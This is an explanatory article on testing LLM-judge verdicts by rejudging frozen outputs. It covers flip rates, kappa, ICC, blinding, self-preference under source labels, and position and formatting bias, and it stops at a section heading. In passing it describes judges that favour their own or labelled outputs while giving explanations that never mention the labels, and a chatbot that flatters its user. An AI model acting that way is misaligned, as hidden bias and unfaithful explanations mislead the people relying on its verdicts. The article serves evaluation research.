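# Testing blind LLM-judge scores by rejudging the same outputs

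## What rejudging holds fixed and what it varies

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or ranks the outputs of other models. Researchers use one when no simple program can check an answer, for example to assess whether an essay is clear or whether a chatbot flattered its user. The judge receives a prompt with the original question, one or more answers and a rubric (the written criteria and scale to apply), and returns a verdict.

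Rejudging tests an LLM judge's verdicts by judging the same unaltered outputs a second time and counting the verdicts that change. The second run may repeat the first exactly, or it may change the order of the outputs, the wording of the rubric or the judge model. The judging is usually blind, meaning that the prompt does not reveal which model or experimental condition produced each output. Because the outputs stay fixed, any change in the verdicts must come from the judging. A score can stay the same through every rejudging and still mislead, either because the model would answer differently if run again or because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

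### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In an invented example, a user asks three chatbots whether to skip the second coat of paint on a garden fence to save money. The first says this is a great idea that will also free up a weekend. The second warns that a single coat may peel within a couple of winters, and that repainting would cost more than the second coat. The third asks what kind of paint it is.

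A judge can score these answers one at a time, giving them, say, 5, 9 and 7 out of 10. It can also compare two and name the better one, or read all three and rank them. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) defines these formats by the number of candidates in the prompt: one for pointwise judging, two for pairwise, and more than two for listwise.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the practice its name, has a slightly different list. It includes pairwise comparison, scoring single answers, and a variant in which the judge also sees a reference solution, but not ranking several answers. The researchers acknowledged that they and others had tried LLM judging before, but theirs was the first systematic study of it. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with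 those of people. The two agreed in more than 80 percent of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure, though specific to a 2023 judge, did a lot to spread the method.

Scoring twenty answers individually takes 20 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 190. Sorting would normally avoid most of those comparisons, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that a judge's pairwise preferences can be circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), in which case no sorted order exists. Pairwise verdicts tend to agree better with human ones, but they are more sensitive to length and tone. They also show position bias, the tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt.

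Scores and direct comparisons can also contradict each other. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a judge that scores one output 5 and another 4 but does not reliably pick the first in a direct comparison, and *TrustJudge* (2025) reports the same inconsistency. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared the two formats on 29 tasks, each with two deliberately close answers. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 with one judge model and 0.36 with the other. Yet when asked which answer was better, the judges gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on roughly three tasks in ten. Switching from scores to comparisons changes the measurement method, so the second run should not be called a repeat of the first.

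### Where the variation comes from

Suppose the second chatbot averages 8.1 over 80 household questions. Another team could run what looks like the same evaluation and get 7.8. The team may have picked different questions, the chatbot may have given different answers because it samples its words partly at random, or the judge may have scored differently.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation from the choice of questions data variance and the variation from the sampling of answers prediction variance. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, add the judge, and write the score of a single answer as a sum:

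$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average score from a panel of judges, $\alpha_i$ is the amount by which question $i$ raises or lowers the score, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the further change due to chance in the model's $j$-th answer to that question. The severity offset $\gamma_\ell$ is the constant amount by which judge $\ell$ scores above or below the panel. The remaining term $\varepsilon$ combines random variation in the judge's scoring with any reaction specific to one judge and one question or answer.

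Now freeze the output, which means storing it once and never regenerating or editing it. Judge it under two set-ups, $\ell$ and $\ell'$, and subtract:

$$X_{ij\ell} - X_{ij\ell'} = (\gamma_\ell - \gamma_{\ell'}) + (\varepsilon_{ij\ell} - \varepsilon_{ij\ell'})$$

The question and answer terms cancel because both runs share them. If the evaluator had asked the chatbot for a new answer before the second run, a difference between two $\beta$ terms would have remained in the sum, and nobody could have told a change in the judging from a change in the answer.

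Rejudging the same answers removes chance variation in the answers from the comparison between the two averages, but each average still depends on which answers happened to be stored. If the second chatbot tells one user in four to skip the second coat, and the stored answer is one of the good ones, a hundred rejudgings will all score that good answer.

Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, put numbers on both kinds of variation. Their benchmark asks chat products questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They collected three fresh sets of responses from each of three products, and a fixed panel of three judge models graded every set three times. Regrading a fixed set moved a product's accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points; fresh responses moved it by 0.25 to 0.45. An evaluator who had only regraded one set from GPT-5.5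 Thinking would have seen the 0.15 and missed a source of variation three times as large. (With three sets per product these standard deviations are themselves rough.)

*WorldCast* (2026), a benchmark for visual generation, also reports two tests. When three judge models rescored the same outputs, score levels shifted but the ranking of the competing models mostly held. When the models generated new outputs three times and one judge scored each round, the standard deviation was at most 0.53 points for overall scores and up to 2.7 for single categories. These figures also include variation in the judge's scoring, so the second test does not cleanly isolate variation in generation.

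Shaik and colleagues found that judging contributed little variance because they kept the panel the same. Its contribution can be much larger when the judge model varies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats each prompt and response in the safety benchmark AILuminate as one fixed item. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the ratings, and judges' disagreements on particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. The judge's share can be even larger in a benchmark's final average, because random variation from questions and answers shrinks as their number grows, while the effect of a judge's consistent harshness or leniency does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94 percent of the variance in the final MT-Bench score to the choice of judge when one judge, drawn from a panel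 of five, scores one answer to each of 80 questions.

### The parts of a judge configuration

Judging involves several choices, and a useful rejudging run has to specify which of them changed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which describes a software library for testing judges, includes the judge model, the rubric and the prompt template among these choices, and notes that evaluators seldom measure or report how reliable the combination is. Yagubyan's definition of a judging trial adds the order of the answers and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the judge's wording is. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) adds the harness, the software through which the request reaches the judge. A bare call sends only the judge prompt, unlike an agent harness. The paper compares the effects of changing the harness and of changing the judge model with the changes that appear when the same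 judge scores the same 378 submissions again.

Together these choices make up the judge configuration.

| Part of the configuration | In the fence example | Rejudging that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model and version | One dated release of one model | Replacing the judge |
| Rubric and surrounding instructions | "Score how well the answer serves the user" | Changing the rubric |
| Output format | A score, a choice between two, or a ranking | Changing the format, with or without a new rubric |
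| Aliases | "Response A", "Response B" in place of the chatbots' names | Drawing a new alias map, the hidden record of which output has which name |
| Order | Which answer comes first in the prompt | Reshuffling positions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, amount of reasoning before the verdict | A deliberate test of the settings |
| Harness | Bare call or agent software | A deliberate test of the harness |

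An unchanged repeat keeps every row of the table the same, so it shows how much scores can vary from the judge's random sampling alone. If an evaluator swaps the judge model and rewrites the rubric at the same time, the result combines the effects of both changes, and there is no way to separate them.

### Counting what moved

The simplest measure is the verdict flip rate, the share of items whose verdict differs between two runs. Suppose a judge compares the second chatbot (X) with the third (Y) on ten questions, then compares the same stored answers again.

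| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | X | X | Y | X | X | Y | X | X | Y | X |
| Run 2 | X | X | Y | X | Y | Y | X | X | X | X |

The verdicts on questions 5 and 9 changed, so the flip rate is 2/10, or 20 percent. X wins seven to three in both runs because the two flips went in opposite directions. If both runs used the same configuration, the 20 percent is the test-retest disagreement.

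Yagubyan uses "flip rate" for something else: the share of 50 trials on one item that went against the majority verdict, with the order of the answers shuffled between trials. His average was 13.6 percent. If 14 percent of trials on an item go against the majority and none end in a tie, two fresh runs would disagree about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Comparing the two measures directly would therefore make one judge look far steadier than the other when only the counting method differs.

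Some agreement comes by chance. A judge that picked X seven times in ten at random would often match its own earlier verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance from how often each verdict occurs. In the table $p_o$ is 0.8. Both runs chose X with frequency 0.7 and Y with frequency 0.3, so $p_e$ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Now suppose X had won nine to one in each run, again with two flips. The flip rate is still 20 percent, but $p_e$ rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11. With so lopsided a set of questions, two flips are all it takes to wipe out any evidence that the judge can tell the cases apart.

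Kappa can also measure a judge's agreement with human labels, which is different from what it measures in the table. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human labels. They report raw agreement of about 85 percent on MT-Bench but a kappa near 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance cannot explain all of it, because 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78 when the three verdicts (A, B or tie) are equally common. Their raw figure leaves out the items that people called a tie, so the two numbers do not seem to cover the same items.

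For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. The version called ICC(2,1) is the share of all variance in the scores that comes from stable differences between outputs:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Because of the middle term in the denominator, the ICC measures absolute agreement, so it falls if a second run scores everything one point lower, even though the order is unchanged. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, one pinned version of GPT-5.4 scored 10,000 stored results three times, and the ICC was between 0.78 and 0.89. Scores for a single task had an average standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points across the runs, while no competitor's mean moved by more than 0.4 points. A judge can therefore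 be consistent enough to rank competitors even if its score on a single item is unreliable.

A low ICC can result from outputs of similar quality, even when the judge isn't noisy. If the quality of the stored outputs has a variance of 4 and the total noise variance is 1, the ICC is 0.80. With the same judge and noise but an output variance of 0.5, it drops to 0.33. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar effect for KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistent the items on a checklist are with one another. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers differed in quality. Reports of such coefficients should therefore include the spread of the outputs.

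### Reliability and validity

Comparing one judging run with another measures reliability (how consistently a measurement repeats), not validity (how well it captures what it is meant to capture). If the fence judge rewarded agreement with the user, it could give the cheerful first answer a 9 in every run and be wrong each time. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Norman and colleagues later found that one judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark objective correctness, its kappa was 0.289, compared with 0.875 for the best judge.

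Other judges may repeat the error too. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, corrects his earlier work on teams of AI agents that plan a trip together. He had planted a wrong destination in one agent's instructions. When the agents could read each other's messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like an error spreading through the team. But the judge had instructions to flag any statement that clashed with the facts, so it counted an agent as hallucinating even when the agent correctly reported a teammate's mistake.

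Rodrigues then had three judge models from three vendors label the saved outputs again, this time separating what an agent asserted from what it merely reported. The increase of 0.265 became a difference of −0.021, which he could not distinguish from zero. When he scored the new labels in the old way, counting every mention of a wrong value, most of the increase returned (0.200). So even three capable judges would have confirmed a false finding if he had asked them the old question. His correction also has weaknesses, because no human has yet checked the labels and the condition with shared messages had only ten trials. He could make the correction only because he had kept the outputs. For a still earlier version of the experiment he had saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can rejudge its outputs.

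## Freezing the outputs and hiding who wrote them

Before the first judging run, the evaluator has to freeze the outputs and decide what to hide from the judge.

### What to store

A usable archive has five parts. A text file with only the three fence answers would be a start, but nobody could properly rejudge them from it a year later.

| Store | Why |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with any system prompt and attached files | The judge needs the user's question to assess how well an answer serves the user |
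| The full output, or an agent's whole transcript with its tool calls | A later rubric may ask about something that a summary leaves out |
| Generation settings: dated model version, provider, temperature, reasoning effort | Another team needs them to generate fresh outputs under the same conditions |
| A hash of every file | It shows whether a file has changed since the first run |
| Exclusions, with the rule behind each | Dropping outputs after seeing their scores can create a difference between models |

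A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different string. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) removed identifying details from four documents and then saved hashes of the cleaned versions. It is safer to keep the raw output, the cleaned copy that the judge reads, a hash of each, and a note of every deletion. The cleaned copy then counts as the frozen output.

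A matching hash does not guarantee that the judge received the whole file. Popov wanted to test whether file names affect scores, but OpenRouter, the service that relayed his requests, cut off the names of uploaded files, so he had to type them into the prompt. The evaluator should also save the exact prompt sent to the judge and the raw reply. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), a study of how models interpret animated triangles, keeps its judges' replies in append-only files, which makes later tampering visible.

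Excluding even a few outputs can noticeably change a chatbot's average score. Suppose the third chatbot returns an empty answer to six of 80 household questions and averages 8.0 on the other 74. Its score is 8.0 if the evaluator leaves out the empty answers and 7.4 if they count as zeros. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator picks it before seeing any scores.

### What to strip, and who keeps the alias map

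Model names can appear not only in the heading above an answer but also in file names, folder paths, document metadata and the field names of a data file. Labels for experimental conditions can appear in the same places, as in a file called `supportive_prompt_03`. Some outputs also include the developer's name in their text, in sentences such as "As an assistant made by Google, I can't see your fence."

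Deleting such sentences entirely from the cleaned copy is usually better than inserting a neutral placeholder, because if only one chatbot ever introduces itself, the placeholder identifies that chatbot. Deletion is suitable only when the sentence has nothing to do with what the rubric measures. If the study is about whether models misstate who made them, the sentence has to stay, and the judging cannot be fully blind.

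Sometimes the judge needs the condition label to score an output. In the triangle study, the right interpretation of a clip depends on whether the clip shows intentions, simple goals or random motion, so the judges saw that label but not which model had produced each interpretation. Evaluators who call their judging blind should specify what information they hid from the judge.

A script should assign the aliases at random and write the alias map to a file that the judging code never reads. In a team, someone who neither writes the rubric nor cleans the data can keep the map until all verdicts are in and the exclusions are final. A lone evaluator can't hide the map as well, but can finish the analysis code using aliases before opening the map. Each verdict should come from a new conversation, because an earlier turn may contain a real name.

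### How far a label moves a verdict

Hiding who wrote the outputs is worthwhile because labels change verdicts on identical text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write blog posts on ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for every title, with no labels, true labels or false ones. Claude chose its own posts 46.7 percent of the time without labels, 60 percent with true labels and 18.5 percent when they carried Gemini's name. Labels shifted votes by as many as 50 percentage points, but ratings of separate qualities by at most 12.

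Ten titles is a small sample. Real names also carry reputations, so Claude may have reacted to Gemini's reputation rather than to the label naming a different model.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), a team at KAIST in South Korea, avoided the reputation problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by using only "your own selection" and "another language model" as labels. The models selected story ingredients instead of writing stories, so no judge could recognise its own phrasing. Ten models each chose 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence ingredients, and did so 30 times. The same ten models then rated the 300 resulting sets from 1 to 7 for originality, depth, coherence and whether the story would be worth telling.

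In the blind round, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best, so the gap could simply reflect good choices. To separate quality from favouritism, the researchers fitted this model:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{own} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{set}} + \varepsilon$$

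The variable "own" is 1 when the judge is scoring its own set and 0 otherwise. The three $u$ terms account for how severe the judge is, how good the selecting model's sets generally are, and how good this particular set is. With these accounted for, $\beta_S$ measures self-preference.

With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was 0.18 points. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, had barely distinguished between the sets, placing at least 81 percent of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. Without those two, $\beta_S$ fell to 0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. On originality alone, the judges were slightly harsher on their own sets. A judge that gives every set about the same score can appear to prefer its own. If the other judges rate its sets as weak, the statistical model treats its higher score for them as self-preference.

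One could still object to dropping two judges after looking at their scores. The researchers also refitted the model on all ten judges, letting the size of the effect differ by judge, and again found no significant self-preference on average. But the effect varied a good deal between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that every judge is free of self-preference.

For the labelled round, the researchers paired each judge's own sets with other models' sets that it had scored almost identically when blind. There were 40 pairs per judge, and the judge scored every set on its own, three times under each label. Half of the labels were therefore false. The average scores were:

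| Real source | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.43 points and the real source by about 0.02. The effect of the real source was small partly because the researchers had matched the pairs on score. All ten judges scored sets higher under the self-label than under the other-label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores under the self-label and lower scores under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the self-label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other-label, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both.

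Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Because a label can shift criteria in different directions, its effect is harder to spot in a total score.

### Why a label effect is hard to subtract

Popov's file-name experiment shows that judges don't all give their own names a fixed bonus, so measuring the bonus once and deducting it would often fail. He took four texts he had written, gave each six file names, such as `Document.md`, `Document_from_Claude.md` and `Document_from_Chen.md`, and asked three recent models to rate the writing from 0 to 10. He repeated each combination 152 times and collected 10,944 scores.

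The average effects were small, typically 0.1 to 0.2 points, but effects on individual documents were much larger and could change direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a short economics answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Gemini 4 Argon scored texts an average of 0.05 points lower under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", but the difference was 0.24 points in Chen's favor on the economics answer and 0.35 points in Sergey's favor on the book extract.

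Four documents are too few to generalise from, so Popov ran a second experiment with 90 model-written texts. Only about 18 percent of the label-related variance in Sonnet's scores was consistent across texts, compared with nearly two thirds for the other two judges. Subtracting a constant would remove only the consistent part.

The effect of a label also depends on how the file reaches the judge. In a small check with one document, Claude's name raised Sonnet's average from 3.56 to 4.25 when Popov put the file name in the prompt. When he uploaded the file through Claude's own software, the average fell from 4.77 to 4.49 with the same name. To measure the size of a label effect, an evaluator has to use the stored outputs and the same harness as the main run.

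Reading the judge's explanations is no substitute for hiding who wrote the outputs. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached claims about origin to pairs of answers and stories, then swapped the claims while keeping the texts in place. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 percent of the time when the prompt credited it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44 percent of the time when the credits were reversed. Overall, texts credited to experts did best, followed by those credited to humans, language models and unknown sources. Claimed dates had an even larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when the prompt dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the dates were swapped.

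The judges explained their verdicts in terms of clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned any of these labels. Both judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. Each comparison used 100 pairs, so a gap of four points means four pairs. The percentages are net figures, so more individual verdicts may have changed than the totals show.

### Five versions of the same prompt

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turned this kind of check into five conditions that anyone with frozen outputs can reuse. The texts stay the same across conditions, and only the information around them changes.

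| Condition | What accompanies the texts |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Correct source labels |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A badge that sounds credible but carries no information |
| Reveal-After | Swapped labels first, then the correct ones once the judge has given a verdict |

The researchers mostly used pairs of summaries that one model had written as paraphrases of each other. They labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional extraction program. After the judges saw the correct labels, they changed 75 to 85 percent of their verdicts. They changed 5 to 22 percent when they first had to write notes with quotations on each criterion and then score from those notes alone.

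Those percentages come from five small open models, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With a plain prompt, the judges almost never declared a tie between the paraphrases, so they were choosing between near-equals, and a label can easily change such a choice. With locked notes, they called most such pairs ties when blind, which probably left fewer firm verdicts to revise. The design also lacks a control in which the judge gets a second turn without new labels, and some models change an answer simply because they are asked about it again.

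The Flip results are also puzzling. With the plain prompt, correct labels moved verdicts towards the side they favoured, but swapped labels hardly did. A judge that relied on labels should have followed the false ones too. The five conditions are a good template, but these results are weak evidence about how current judges would respond to them.

### What remains when the names are gone

Chae and colleagues found no average self-preference in blind judging, but their judges had no prose to read. In Popov's second experiment, the judges scored whole texts by GPT, Claude and Gemini models under a neutral file name. GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than its severity and each writer's general quality would predict, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. Hiding names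 had not made these judges neutral. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical comparison, naming the models slightly reduced self-preference.

Formatting is the easiest of the remaining cues to measure. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested nine ways of reducing bias in five judge models released in 2024 and 2025. Part of the test consisted of pairs with the same content, once in plain prose and once in Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The ideal verdict was a tie. The style bias is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose:

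$$b_{\text{style}} = P(\text{prefers Markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose})$$

It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias, measured the same way with identical answers, never exceeded 0.04. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57 percent of the time, while four of the five judges chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time. Markdown may be easier to read, which would justify preferring it, but the wide gap suggests that these judges favor it more than human readers do. Two readers are too few to be representative.

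The judges differed in how they treated length. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the padded one (0.24 to 0.44 on the same kind of scale), GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12). All five usually preferred the longer answer when it was more complete.

None of the nine strategies reliably removed these preferences. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the clearest improvement, lowering Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Combining reasoning with a detailed rubric and swapped positions raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58 to 69.5 percent, but Claude still favoured Markdown, and its style bias rose slightly to 0.73.

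### Rewriting the outputs changes the evidence

Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. A script can make the formatting uniform easily and predictably by stripping Markdown from every file. But style also includes wording, and removing it would mean rewording the answers. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that it is hard to put a response into another model's style without changing its quality.

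Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried light and heavy rewording. They used reading-comprehension questions with known answers and looked at pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it as its own and less likely to prefer it. With Mistral Small, for example, correct verdicts rose from 27 to 34 percent. Human raters found the edited answers as good as the originals.

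The researchers then had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge. Self-recognition and self-preference went up. With the differences in style gone, the judges seemed to pick the answer whose conclusion they agreed with and to identify it as their own. Rewriting can't remove this cue without changing what the answer says.

Rewording is even riskier when the rubric scores the wording itself. The first fence answer calls skipping the second coat a great idea. If a rewriter turns this into "One coat is an option", the answer sounds less like a particular chatbot but also loses most of its flattery. So the original should remain the main evidence. An evaluator can judge a reworded copy as a separate test, with its own hash, after people who don't know the test's purpose have checked that the trait in question survived. If the result holds only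 for the originals, the scores alone can't show whether style influenced the judge or the rewording removed part of the behaviour.

### Testing whether the judge can guess the source

An output's content can reveal its experimental condition even when no label remains. Suppose the second chatbot answers 80 questions, 40 of them under an instruction to be supportive. Some of those 40 answers may begin "Since you'd like some encouragement". In Rodrigues's experiment, only agents that could read each other's messages could report a teammate's mistake, so any such report reveals the condition. Tool logs, the number of turns and typical lengths can also reveal it.

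Asking a judge which answer it wrote tests blinding directly. Mahbub and Feng did this with pairs of answers, in a separate conversation from the evaluation. The separation matters because a question about authorship could influence the verdict. On the judges' wrong answers, self-recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. Overall recognition ranged from 76 percent for GPT-OSS 20B to 8 percent for Mistral Small. If the judges had to choose one of the two answers, the 8 percent rate doesn't show that blinding worked, because a judge that is wrong 92 percent of the time can tell the answers apart very well.

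For the 80 fence-style answers, the evaluator would describe both conditions to the judge and ask, one answer at a time, which condition produced it. Guessing gets about 40 right, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the answers are independent, guessing would get 52 or more right roughly once in 200 tries. It also helps to try a crude rule, such as assigning the longer half of the answers to the supportive condition. If that rule also gets about 52 right, length alone may explain the leak.

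A judge may guess correctly because of an irrelevant trace, such as the phrase about encouragement, or because the answer is flattering, which is the effect under study. Repeating the guesses on a copy with the suspicious phrases removed helps to separate the two explanations. If accuracy falls to chance, the correct guesses depended on those phrases.

Clues to which model wrote an output don't necessarily affect its score. In the KAIST study, a simple statistical classifier could identify which of the ten models had chosen a set of story ingredients 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance, yet the blind scores showed no overall self-preference.

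The Flip condition gives a rough idea of how much a leak could distort the scores. Suppose the supportive answers score 1.2 points worse than the plain ones in blind judging, and the evaluator then rejudges the same answers with explicit condition labels, half of them false. If a false label moves scores by only 0.1 points on average, a subtler hint in the text is unlikely to explain the 1.2-point gap. If it moves them by a full point, the blind result is in doubt until the evaluator has dealt with the leak. Label effects can vary widely between documents, so the evaluator should look at individual answers as well as the average.

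## Shuffling aliases and positions

After removing the real names, the evaluator still has to choose an alias and a prompt position for each output. Most protocols tie the alias to the position, because "Response A" almost always comes first. The position bias that studies report is therefore usually the combined effect of position and alias.

Suppose an evaluator has stored two answers to each of 100 household questions. The chatbot wrote one under an instruction to be supportive (the treated answer) and the other without it (the plain answer). A judge has to pick the better answer from each pair. The evaluator runs all 100 pairs in four arrangements, and the treated answer wins this often:

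| | Treated answer is "A" | Treated answer is "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Treated answer comes first | 70% | 64% |
| Treated answer comes second | 56% | 50% |

The four rates average 60 percent, which is the balanced estimate of how often the treated answer wins. It wins 67 percent of the time when it comes first and 53 percent when it comes second, so the position effect is 14 points. It wins 63 percent as A and 57 percent as B, so the alias effect is 6 points. The alias gap is the same in both rows, so the two effects add up.

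If alias A always comes first, as in most studies, only the 70 and 50 percent cells remain. Their average is still 60 percent, so the comparison between the two answers doesn't change. But the 20-point gap between the cells combines the position and alias effects, and the data can't separate them.

An evaluator who uses only one order gets a less reliable result. The result is 70 percent if the treated answer always comes first. If the plain answer always comes first, it is 50 percent, and the instruction seems to have made no difference.

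Some datasets come with this fault. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Norman and colleagues note that its standard loading script always puts the better answer in position A, so a judge that answered "A" every time would get a perfect score.

### Four designs and what they cost

| Design | Calls per item and judge | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random map | 1 | Neither effect for a single item; both across many items |
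| Both orders, A always first | 2 | Quality from the combined effect |
| Full crossing | 4 | Quality, position and alias |
| Rotation of *k* candidates | *k* | Quality from position |

A script draws a new random map of order and aliases for every item and judge. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Khan, 2026) used a version of this method in a small study where five models ranked one another's answers. Each judge got the answers in its own random order under names such as "Answer 1", and Khan stored the map separately.

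Random orders balance out only on average. With 80 pairs, the treated answer comes first at least 48 or at most 32 times in about one run in ten. If it comes first 48 times and the combined effect is 20 points, the estimate is off by 2 points. The evaluator can avoid this by shuffling a list with exactly 40 of each order.

Separate maps for each judge also prevent one unlucky draw from biasing all the judges in the same direction, which could look like agreement. But two judges may then disagree because they saw different orders. To compare the judges themselves, it's better to give them the same orders.

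Judging both orders doubles the number of judgments. Zheng and colleagues proposed calling a pair a tie when the two verdicts conflict, and the practice has spread widely, according to *From Generation to Judgment*. In the example, if every reversal favoured the answer in first place, 100 pairs would give 50 wins for the treated answer, 30 for the plain one and 20 ties. The order (or the alias) decided the verdict in those 20 pairs, which is different from the judge finding the answers equally good, so the evaluator should store both verdicts as well as the combined result.

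Full crossing covers all four cells of the table. *CalibraEval* (2024) proposes a correction for judges with such biases. It uses the same four combinations, on the assumption that an unbiased judge would pick the same answer in all of them.

The evaluator can also separate the two effects with only two calls per pair by randomly dividing the pairs into two halves. Each pair is judged in both orders, with alias A always first in one half and alias B always first in the other. In the example, the win rates differ by 70 − 50 = 20 points in one half and by 64 − 56 = 8 points in the other. The 20 points are the position effect plus the alias effect, and the 8 points are the position effect minus the alias effect, so the position effect is 14 points and the alias effect is 6. However, if the alias mattered only in one position, that would look like a difference between the two halves of the questions.

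Five candidates have 120 possible orders. Rotation uses only five of them, moving each candidate one place at a time until it has appeared in every position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes rotation as the main established remedy for order effects in multiple-choice questions. The aliases need a separate shuffle, because otherwise alias A will still always come first.

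A simple rotation also leaves the neighbours almost unchanged. With four outputs W, X, Y and Z, X comes straight after W in three of the four orders. A Williams square fixes this:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

In a balanced Latin square, every output appears in each position once and immediately after every other output once. Such a square exists for any even number of outputs.

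Balancing is especially useful for long lists. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found the most position bias when the judge had to produce a ranked list directly. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested a related task, in which a model picks one of up to 20 categories for a text, and found that order changed the answer more often as the number of options grew. Order mostly affected which of its few highest-rated options the model picked. If judges behave the same way, a shuffle will rarely make a bad output win, but it may well change which of the best few does.

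Order can matter even when the judge sees only one output. If a rubric lists the possible scores with a description of each, the judge can favour scores in certain positions on the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) balances out this bias by placing every score in every position equally often.

### How much order matters in practice

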